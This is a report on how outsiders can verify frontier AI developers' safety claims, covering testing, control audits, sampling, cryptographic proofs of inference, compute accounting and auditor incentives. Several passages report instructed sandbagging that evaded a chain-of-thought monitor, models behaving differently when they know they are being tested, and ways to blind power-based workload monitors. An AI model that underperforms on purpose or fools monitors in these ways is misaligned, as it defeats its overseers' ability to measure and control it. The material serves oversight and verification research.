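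One partial check is to exclude the runs in which a model mentions being tested and see whether the result holds. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 simulated tasks that it built from its staff's past coding work. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, the difference was about 57%. This suggests that stated awareness does not explain Astra's better result, but it cannot rule out awareness that neither model wrote down.

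Li and colleagues want developers to publish awareness scores beside their safety results. Without an awareness score, a pass shows that the model behaved well in the test, but not how much of that behaviour would continue in ordinary use.

### Deliberate underperformance

The main worry in testing for dangerous abilities is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which could keep a model's score below the threshold at which the developer must apply a safeguard.

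OpenAI tested whether it could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling Astra to underperform. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then told Astra to hide the underperformance from a monitor that read its chain of thought. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's cases, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

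Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it sandbags without being told to. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no instances of sandbagging. How reassuring this is depends on how many instances the monitoring would have caught. A verifier can measure that by telling the model to sandbag, as OpenAI did, and counting how often the monitoring catches it.

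*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies to AI a method psychologists use to detect people who fake an impairment. Someone who does not know the answers to a four-choice test will get about 25% right by luck. Someone who scores far below that must know many of the answers to avoid them. But when the researchers told small models to underperform, the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. The method would also have missed Astra, whose reduced score was still far above chance. A sandbagging model only needs to fall just short of the developer's threshold, which for a test like OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions could mean dropping from 85% to 79%.

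Other researchers have recovered hidden abilities by adding random noise to a model's weights, which can disrupt the underperformance and raise the score. A verifier can do this only with white-box access.

### Rerunning the developer's tests

A verifier can check a developer's reported results by repeating some of the tests. The Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A model that narrowly misses a threshold for automating AI research is an obvious candidate for repeat testing, because a small error in the result could change what the developer has to do.

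To repeat a developer's test, the verifier needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts, the scoring rules and the settings. Before starting, the verifier should decide how large a difference in scores would count as a discrepancy, since models can answer the same question differently each time. The verifier then runs the test as the developer described it and compares the scores. If they match, the verifier can reword the prompts slightly to check whether the result depends on the exact wording.

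Rerunning tests can expose ordinary mistakes. Nineteen days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests, which it had configured wrongly. It also found that the public scoring program for one hacking benchmark could not accurately identify which flaw a model had exploited, so it added a better check. OpenAI caught both problems itself, but an outsider with the right access could have found them too.

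A purely random sample is a weak check on a long list of results. If five of 100 reported results are wrong and the verifier reruns 20 at random, the sample has a 32% chance of missing all five. This is a good reason to pick the most important results deliberately. Some random choices are still useful, because otherwise the developer could predict which results nobody will check.

Safeguards can complicate independent tests of a model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when safeguards flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's programming tool, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the tool recorded the switch in a separate log. Independent testers who did not search that log could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. Through the interface that most testers used, a flagged prompt produced a refusal, and they had to decide whether to count it as a failure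 or let the weaker model try. Verifiers need access without these safeguards to check a capability claim, but they need the safeguards on to check the released product.

A successful rerun also repeats any flaw in the test's design, so both parties could get the same irrelevant score. A verifier with limited time might rerun only the few tests whose results determine whether a threshold applies, and use the remaining time for a different test of the same ability, with questions the developer has never seen.

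## Checking records, controls and staff practice

Rerunning a developer's tests can confirm a score, but it can't show whether anyone reviewed the score before the model's release, whether a former employee can still copy the weights, or whether the company reported an incident on time. To check promises like these, an auditor has to find out what people did. Companies usually rely on controls to keep such promises, such as a sign-off that engineers need before releasing a model. According to the law firm Cooley, Illinois law will require auditors of large frontier developers to assess internal controls from 2028.

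### Whether a control exists and whether it worked

A control can fail because people ignore it, or because its design wouldn't prevent the problem even if everyone followed it. An earlier standard for auditing companies' financial controls, published by the US securities regulator (the SEC), has separate tests for design and operation, which come after a step called a walkthrough.

Suppose a developer promises that a safety committee will review every model before release. In a walkthrough, the auditor picks one recent release and follows it from the first test results to the day customers could use it. Each person involved shows the auditor the documents and screens they used. The auditor might find that the release software accepts an engineer's command whether or not the committee has approved the model. That is a design failure, even if the committee has reviewed every model so far.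 PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard from the body that oversees auditors of US listed companies, applies the same principle to financial controls, which can have a material weakness even when the accounts contain no material error.

AS 2201 also tells auditors to consider whether managers can override the controls. At an AI developer, the auditor would ask whether the chief executive could order a release without the committee's approval, and whether the order would leave a record.

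Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, list five techniques that auditors use to gather evidence under an international assurance standard. Applied to the safety committee, they might look like this:

| Technique | What the auditor does | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Reads the signed review and compares its date with the release date | The committee may have signed without reading the evidence |
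| Observation | Sits in on a committee meeting | Members may be more careful with an auditor in the room |
| Inquiry | Asks members what they saw and when | They may misremember, or protect their employer |
| Confirmation | Asks an outside testing firm when it delivered its results | The firm knows only about its own work |
| Re-performance | Tries to release a dummy model without approval | The block may have been off last month |

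System logs can cover the whole audit period, so they are often the best evidence that a control kept working, provided the people being audited can't edit them. To check that every model was reviewed, the auditor has to start from the release log and look for each model's review, which can expose a model released without one. Starting from the review committee's minutes would miss that model, because the minutes only include models that went to the committee.

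The auditor can compare the accounts able to copy model weights with the current staff list to look for people who have left or changed jobs. The auditor can then try to copy a weights file using an account that lacks permission.

Compliance with reporting deadlines can be hard to check. Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they learn enough to reasonably believe that one occurred. An auditor can easily find the date of the report, but may have to read engineers' messages and alerts from monitoring systems to establish when the 72 hours began. The auditor may also find incidents in those messages that the company never reported.

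Interviews help explain the records. An auditor will usually learn more from the engineers who release models than from the manager who wrote the procedure. Auditors also tend to learn more by asking to see the last release than by asking whether staff follow the rules.

A whistleblower can tell the auditor where to look. In 2021 Frances Haugen released internal Facebook documents revealing that the company's recommendation system amplified divisive content, which its public policies would not have shown. The auditor checks a whistleblower's accusation against the logs for the release or incident in question. The auditor can also test the reporting channel as a control by tracing past reports to see who read each one, how quickly, and what they did about it.

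Auditors can save time by using checks that the company's own staff have made. Under AS 2201, they may do so if those staff are competent and objective, but should do more of the work themselves as the risk rises. They may not use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent. A developer's safety researchers may know a model better than anyone else, but if they helped build it, the auditor should be wary of relying on their review.

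### How many records to examine

A company may make thousands of decisions a year that require a review, too many for an auditor to read. The auditor can draw a random sample instead. If 5% of the decisions skipped the review, the chance that 59 random records are all in order is:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

If 5% of reviews were skipped, a random sample of 59 records has about a 95% chance of including at least one skipped review. Finding none in the sample therefore only puts an upper limit on the share of reviews skipped, about 5% with 95% confidence. Repeated attacks on a safeguard likewise only put an upper limit on its failure rate when none succeeds.

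Auditors often use small samples. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) examined audits of large online platforms and found that EY typically tested 25 records when there were more than 250. If 5% of records fail, a sample of 25 has a 72% chance of including at least one failure. Even if all 25 are in order, the true failure rate could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. When EY found an exception, it extended the sample to at least 40. This helps to show how common a known failure is, but not to detect failures that the first 25 records missed.

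A small sample may be reasonable if the auditor has other grounds for trusting the control. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2001), written for audits of the US government, bases the amount of sampling on how effective the auditor expects the control to be and how many deviations they expect. The auditor should explain those expectations, since readers can't otherwise judge whether the sample was large enough.

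Sampling works badly for rare decisions. Suppose a developer released 20 models and one skipped its review, which is also a failure rate of 5%. For populations under 250, EY tested 10% of the records, with a minimum of five. Five of the 20 releases would have only a 25% chance of including the bad one. To reach 95%, the auditor would need 19, so they should examine all 20. (The simple formula above doesn't apply here, because each record drawn noticeably changes the odds for the rest. A standard from the technical standards body ASTM (2023) uses the hypergeometric distribution for such small populations.)

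Frontier developers make few major releases, so an auditor can usually review the records for every one and use sampling only for frequent events, such as requests for access to model weights. A low failure rate in these events can be misleading. If 2% of requests skipped approval, the auditor needs to know whether they were routine or came from people with no reason to access the weights. A random sample is likely to contain few requests of the second kind, so the auditor should also select high-risk records to check.

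### What an ISO certificate establishes

Some companies pay a certifier to check their controls against ISO/IEC 42001. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to direct its AI work. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, run internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out.

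The certifier reviews the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits at least once a year. A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that the documented routines exist and that the certifier found them working in the part of the company that the certificate covers. Readers should check which part that is.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish that any model is safe, because the standard sets no limit on a model's dangerous abilities and no minimum strength for its safeguards. Each company decides how much risk it will accept, so two certified developers could reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model. The certifier also does not check every promise in a developer's safety framework. Anthropic, for example, announced its certificate in January 2025, but an auditor would still have to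 examine its Responsible Scaling Policy separately.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management system certifiers. Certifiers need people who understand both AI and auditing, and must allow enough time for the size and complexity of the organisation's AI work. These rules should make it harder to sell a certificate after a brief review of documents. But they concern audits of management systems, so a certifier can follow them without measuring what a model can do or testing whether its safeguards can be broken.

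### Compulsory audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union already requires large technology companies to undergo this kind of audit. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report. The Act covers areas such as illegal content, advertising and the protection of children. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, a frontier developer's product, to the list of services subject to these rules (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The deadline for meeting the extra duties is the end of December, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

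Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* The social network X chose a consultancy, FTI Consulting. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
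| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Positive opinions on individual duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Most services failed overall but passed on most duties. In 2025, auditors most often gave negative opinions on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. They did so in 43% of reports.

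The overall figures are less reliable than they appear. The 84% figure for 2024 represents 16 services, but Compact's *From regulation to reality*, also by KPMG authors, counted 18 with adverse or qualified opinions. In 2025, X received no negative opinion on any single duty, yet its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason.

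The fall in negative opinions on individual duties may reflect real improvement, but the shares exclude the duties that auditors declined to judge. KPMG also audits platforms under the Act, so it has some interest in showing that the system works.

Researchers have been much more critical. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties because the Commission was investigating them. EY argued that the Commission might hold contrary evidence, although it also said that Facebook had cooperated fully. Holznagel sees no legal basis for withholding conclusions on these grounds. Doing so also leaves the public without an audit conclusion where there is most reason to want one. In 2024, for example, KPMG gave no conclusion on TikTok's general duty to protect minors. In July 2026 the Commission accused TikTok of failing to meet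 the safety standards for minors (MediaPost, *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The audits also had weak criteria. EY agreed with Meta, Facebook's owner, not to give opinions on what the law meant. It used the Act's own wording as the criterion and, where Meta had defined a term, used Meta's definition. Under one of these definitions, a "timely" decision on a complaint could take 72 hours. EY was therefore partly checking whether Meta had followed its own reading of the law, though the report did make Meta's definitions public.

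Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok handled three duties in the first round. The Act bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. EY passed Facebook, accepting the ages users gave for themselves as reasonable certainty. It also passed YouTube, saying it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that the service distinguished minors from adults, but it published no accuracy figure.

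KPMG, by contrast, admitted it could not tell whether TikTok's controls over recommendations had worked throughout the period, and gave TikTok a negative conclusion. The comparison covers only four public reports, and confidential annexes may contain better evidence. Even so, a reader could easily have taken KPMG's admission as a sign that TikTok was worse than the others.

FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on a platform's handling of systemic risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations and replaced it with BDO, an accounting firm, for the second round. BDO withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation.

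### Box-ticking

Critics say that process audits turn into box-ticking. They say the auditor confirms that the company has the right documents and holds the right meetings, and the company passes without anyone learning whether its product is safe. Brundage and colleagues, who want many more AI audits, also warn that these could become a "checkbox exercise".

The first round of DSA audits largely supports this. Albert reviewed all 19 reports and found that, on systemic risks, auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process and linked each risk to a stated remedy. The Act also requires platforms to do a new risk assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do an assessment, instead of judging whether a particular launch should have had one.

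Experience does not always prevent this problem. PCAOB (2013) reported that in 46 of the 309 US company audits covered by its 2010 inspections, or 15%, the audit firm had given an opinion on internal controls without enough evidence. These firms had been doing such work for years. Inspectors tend to pick riskier audits, so the rate across all audits was probably lower.

FTI's more thorough audits under the same law support the case for process audits. X told FTI that it had assessed the risks of its data practices separately, but failed to produce the assessment. FTI also questioned X's policy of leaving more borderline posts up while limiting their reach, which X had counted only as a remedy although it could also create risk. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in the third round FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting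 minors for the second year running. Pornhub had a written risk assessment with reasons for refusing site-wide age checks. FTI rejected those reasons, whereas a box-ticking auditor could have simply recorded that the document existed.

The criticism therefore applies to many of these audits, but not to process audits in general. A developer that released a safe model without the required review has still broken its promise, and only an audit of its conduct would reveal this. But good paperwork should not be enough to pass. Scott and Jahangir note that even the 2026 reports don't cover whether platforms keep their users safe.

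Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also simulate users and record what a platform's algorithms show them. An auditor could compare the advertisements shown to simulated children and adults, without relying on the company's description of its settings. Auditors of AI developers can test controls in the same way. If a company says its staff respond within an hour when an AI agent leaves its assigned task, the auditor can stage such an event without warning and time the response.

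## Proving facts about models and computing without disclosing secrets

An auditor needs the company to grant access before reading a log or rerunning a test, and the company may have good reason to refuse. Auditors also have secrets, such as their test questions. Several methods let one side prove a fact to the other without revealing the underlying material. In the scheme Brundage and colleagues propose, AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits would rely on such methods.

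| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the verifier still takes on trust | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight commitment | The model's weights and a random number | A short string that fixes the weights | That the company's servers run the committed model | Standard cryptography; prototypes for AI audits |
| Enclave attestation | Encrypted weights, test code and questions | A test result signed by the chip | The chip's maker and the software in the enclave | Deployed for private chats; a prototype for audits |
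| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model, a prompt and an output | A proof that the model produced the output | The cryptography and the proof software | Prototypes |
| Statistical signature | Answers from the public service and a reference model | A verdict on whether the two differ | That the reference model is the audited one | Research tools that work with ordinary customer access |
| Compute accounting | A list of chips, declared jobs and sensor readings | The amount of computing left unexplained | That the list of chips is complete | A proposal; sensors tested on one chip and in simulation |

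### Committing to a model

Suppose an auditor tests a model in March and wants to know in June whether the developer still has the same one. In March, the developer puts the weights and a random number through a public formula and publishes the short string that comes out, called a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the string reveals nothing about the weights and that the developer cannot feasibly find different weights that match it. In June, someone repeats the calculation on the weights the developer supplies and compares the strings.

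Checking a commitment to a model's weights requires the weights themselves, so on its own a commitment only helps a verifier with white-box access. The weights must also match exactly. Developers often compress a model to run it more cheaply, and the compressed copy won't match even if it behaves almost identically. A match shows that the developer has the committed weights, but not that its servers use them to answer customers.

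The scheme in *IMMACULATE* (2026) extends commitments to the model's answers. The provider commits to its full-precision model, then records the scores behind each choice the model makes and commits to those as well. An auditor can later pick answers at random to check. The records take up about 1 KB per token (a word or part of one), even for the largest open models. The cryptographic proofs described below can also use commitments. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, the developer needs to make such a commitment only once and can reuse it in later audits.

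### Running the test in an enclave

An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that runs a test inside one:

1. The enclave starts, and the chip signs a statement of which software it loaded, using a key that nobody can extract.
2. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions.
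3. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and releases one overall result.
4. The chip signs a record that ties the result to that model, code and set of questions, and the enclave publishes the record in a public log.
5. When a customer later sends a prompt to an enclave, it checks that the model it has loaded matches the log, and stops if it doesn't.

The enclave can also compress a model and sign a record that the compressed version came from the original, which deals with the problem of mismatched copies. The auditor then has to accept that the compressed version behaves enough like the original.

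The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It produced 1.84 tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip (GPU) produced 202 tokens a second and cost $0.12 per 100,000. Most of the gap came from the enclave's use of general-purpose processors, and Schnabl and colleagues thought GPUs with enclaves could cut the overhead to about fivefold.

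Frontier models run across many GPUs, and early GPU enclaves did not protect such multi-GPU setups well. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that Nvidia's H100 encrypted neither its main memory nor the links between chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips encrypt those links, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Even so, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judged that enclaves on AI chips needed more research before regulators could rely on them.

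Everyone involved has to trust the chip's maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' enclaves, so that readers can choose which maker's signature to trust. But a flaw in any one enclave could leak the weights or the questions.

Some companies already sell enclaves to customers who want to keep their chats private, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing the idea. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two break-ins at such companies that month. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the enclave worked as designed, but an attacker ran malicious code through a flaw in the software inside it. Outside reviewers had noticed in August that this software's controls had no password. The enclave's signature correctly identified the software, but someone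 still had to review and fix it. An auditor who relies on an enclave should check that the company is really using it and review the code that the signature identifies.

### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in a chip with mathematics. The developer proves that a committed model turned a given prompt into a given output, and the proof reveals nothing else about the model. In outline, the newest systems work like this:

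1. The developer commits to the weights of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary models round decimals, and the results vary slightly from one machine to another, so there is no single correct answer to prove.
2. The developer runs the model on the prompt and commits to the intermediate values.
3. The proof software expresses a correct run as equations between those values, and turns the equations into polynomials.
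4. It then tests the polynomials at random points that the developer could not predict. Two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable agree at no more than *d* points, so a false calculation almost never passes when the points come from a large enough set.
5. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the output, without needing the weights.

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) applied this to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens, one GPU produced the proof in 92.5 seconds, which cost 6.4 cents at public prices. The proof was 134.8 MiB, and one processor core checked it in 19 seconds. This is much faster than zkLLM, an earlier system that took around 15 minutes for a model of up to 13 billion parameters. But each Sable proof leaks a little information, so the proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that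 about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights and works on models as large as Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes FlashProve as a prototype. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, each proof is about 18.8 MB and covers a window of 1,024 tokens, but by default it checks only the token that follows the window. FlashProve also can't show that a reply is complete, because a truncated reply looks the same as a short one.

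Both systems are still slow. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives FlashProve's proving time as 71 to 93 times the time an efficient server needs to read the same text. An auditor could accept this overhead for a sample of answers, but a company could hardly do so for every customer.

The whole-number version is a more awkward problem because it differs slightly from the model that companies serve. Sable's version and the original have the same most likely next token 86.3% of the time. A company that wants its proofs to cover the model its customers use would have to serve the whole-number version, and might need to repeat some of its safety tests.

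Song's alternative leaves the company's servers unchanged, allows for rounding differences and checks a random sample of the calculation. The company could keep generating proofs until the sample happened to miss the wrong parts, so the sample has to be large. If half the calculation is wrong, 105 random checks all miss it with probability 2^−105, and a company that made 2^64 attempts would succeed with a probability of about 2^−41. But at those settings a company can skip just under half of the computation, or replace the same share of the tokens, and still pass every time. Lowering the limit to a tenth means each proof takes about 6.6 times as much computing. The method is also at an early stage, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU.

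*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method that gives less certainty. The verifier follows a few random paths back through the network from output to input and checks the arithmetic along each one. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The method can catch a company that substitutes a very different model, but it may miss smaller changes, and it reveals some of the model's internal numerical values.

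### Comparing the answers

A verifier can also check whether a provider has swapped the audited model for another by comparing the public service's behaviour with a reference copy of the audited model. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the auditor sends prompts to the service, then calculates how likely the reference copy would have been to write each answer. The auditor needs only the text of the answers from the provider. The paper's example is an open model with 27 billion parameters.

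Statistical tests are poor at detecting a provider that takes only some of its answers from another model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried an established test on a service that did this for 20% of its answers. The test detected the swap about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest provider. Honest providers can also fail because the same model gives slightly different results under different software. A dishonest provider might recognise the auditor's prompts and send them to the right model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

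Few outsiders have a reference copy of a closed model. An embedded evaluator might be able to collect answers from the public service as an anonymous customer, then compare them with answers from a reference copy inside the company. This would take much less computation than a cryptographic proof, but it could not establish which model produced any particular answer.

### A valid proof and a false conclusion

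Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a filter will correctly classify at least 99% of requests as dangerous or harmless. The auditor chooses a public set of 1,000 requests and shows it to the developer. The developer then trains a filter, commits to it, and supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the filter classifies 992 of the requests correctly. The proof is valid, and the developer installs exactly that filter. The auditor reports that the developer has kept its promise, but the filter correctly classifies fewer than 300 of 1,000 new requests of the same kind.

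Luck and colleagues produced a gap like the one in this example in an experiment. Their model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. They had designed the training data around the audit and then trained the model normally, so a proof of honest training would not have exposed the trick. They examined nine published certification schemes and found that six were at least partly vulnerable.

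The auditor could have prevented this by making the developer commit to the filter and then drawing fresh requests. Even 20 requests would have been enough, since a filter this bad would probably get about six right. The auditor would also have to keep the requests secret or discard them afterwards, because a developer that learned them could prepare for the next audit.

Even with a good test, a verifier could still reach the same false conclusion if the developer passed with the committed filter but ran a cheaper one for half its customers. The proof would remain valid because it covers only the committed filter. To catch the switch, the verifier would need a proof or an enclave's signature for the answers customers receive, or a statistical comparison sensitive enough to detect it.

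### Accounting for computing

None of these methods reveals a model that the developer never mentioned. Compute accounting addresses this gap. The verifier estimates how much computing the developer's chips could have done, subtracts the computing used for jobs that the developer has declared and proved, and examines what remains. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this as a way to prove a negative, such as that a company has trained no model above a certain size.

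Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and it can account for 6.8 million. If each chip performs at most 10^15 operations a second, the missing 400,000 hours could hold:

400,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 operations

That is under 2% of the 10^26 operations at which SB 53 applies, so the gap is too small to hide a training run of that size. A developer with a million chips could hide one in a gap of the same percentage.

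Honest developers will have gaps as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A developer might declare a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The verifier also has to know about every chip, because the operations in a secret data centre would be missing from the total.

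Someone must also check that the declared jobs are what the developer says they are. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power cable of a single GPU. A program learned the electrical pattern of the declared work, which was answering requests or sitting idle, and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 scored training sessions that Kimpson had hidden among the declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

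The method depends on a clean recording of the declared work, and Kimpson found that a cheat could spoil the recording by adding a small amount of training to it. The alarm threshold came from 340 five-second samples. Adding 18 samples of training (90 seconds) reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero without causing any false alarms, so the verifier would have had no sign that the monitor had stopped working.

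A meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install than a sensor on every chip. Training makes power use rise and fall about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that looks for this rhythm. It found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, training with that disguise needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. These figures come from a model of a data centre, and a real one may contain other equipment with a similar rhythm.

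*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview whose writer disclaims expertise, concludes that tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed shut. An auditor of a single company can already try to add up its computing, but only from the company's own records of its chips and what they did.

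## Payment, selection and independence

The company under audit often chooses the auditor, pays the fees and decides whether to renew the contract, an arrangement called the auditee-pays model. If the work needs inside access, the company also decides who gets in and when they leave. An auditor who finds a breach therefore has a reason to please the company, and can usually do so without lying, by describing the breach as minor or dropping a finding that would be hard to prove.

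### When a false pass pays

Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer has broken a promise, and considers passing it anyway. A simple model of that choice uses four quantities:

- *q*, the chance that an honest report would lose the client
- *V*, the future fees from that client
- *p*, the chance that someone would detect the false pass
- *L*, the penalty the auditor would then suffer

On average the false pass saves the auditor *qV* and costs *pL*, so it pays when:

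*qV* > *pL*

If *q* is 0.5, *V* is $10 million and *L* is $20 million, the auditor expects to save $5 million. Honesty pays better only if the chance of detection exceeds 5 ÷ 20, or 25%.

Better detection is not always enough to deter a false pass. If the client were worth $50 million in future fees, the expected saving would be $25 million. That is more than the whole penalty, so the auditor would profit from a false pass even if it were certain to be caught. *L* is larger for an auditor with many clients, because a scandal could drive all of them away.

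The chance of detection also depends on what the auditor does. An invented test result leaves evidence that a reviewer can check, but a reviewer would struggle to show that anything was wrong if the auditor only gave the company the benefit of the doubt on a close question. The model leaves out auditors who would never pass a company falsely, whatever they were paid, and those who favour a client without noticing.

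### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that different incentives produce different findings comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the study hired and paid private firms, which were supposed to visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the regulator.

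The rules required auditors to have scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off firms that filed false reports. But taking the required measurements at a typical textile factory cost around 40,000 rupees, and plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 (roughly $480) for an audit, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

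The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Random assignment put 233 of them under new rules, and the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
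- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. They could then compare what auditors had reported with what the plants were emitting.

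| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of reported over actual compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, compared with 59% in the back-checks. Auditors apparently favoured figures just inside the limit because these made a plant look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though some readings still clustered just below the limit.

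Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it audited a plant under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result. These auditors could report accurately when the terms of their work changed. This counts against a theory, which Duflo and colleagues take from psychologists, that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it impossible to stay impartial.

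Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. The difference was 0.30 for water pollutants, and smaller and statistically insignificant for air pollutants. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

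Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The regulator did use those penalties, cutting off utilities at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Honest audits would probably have reduced pollution less if nobody had acted on them.

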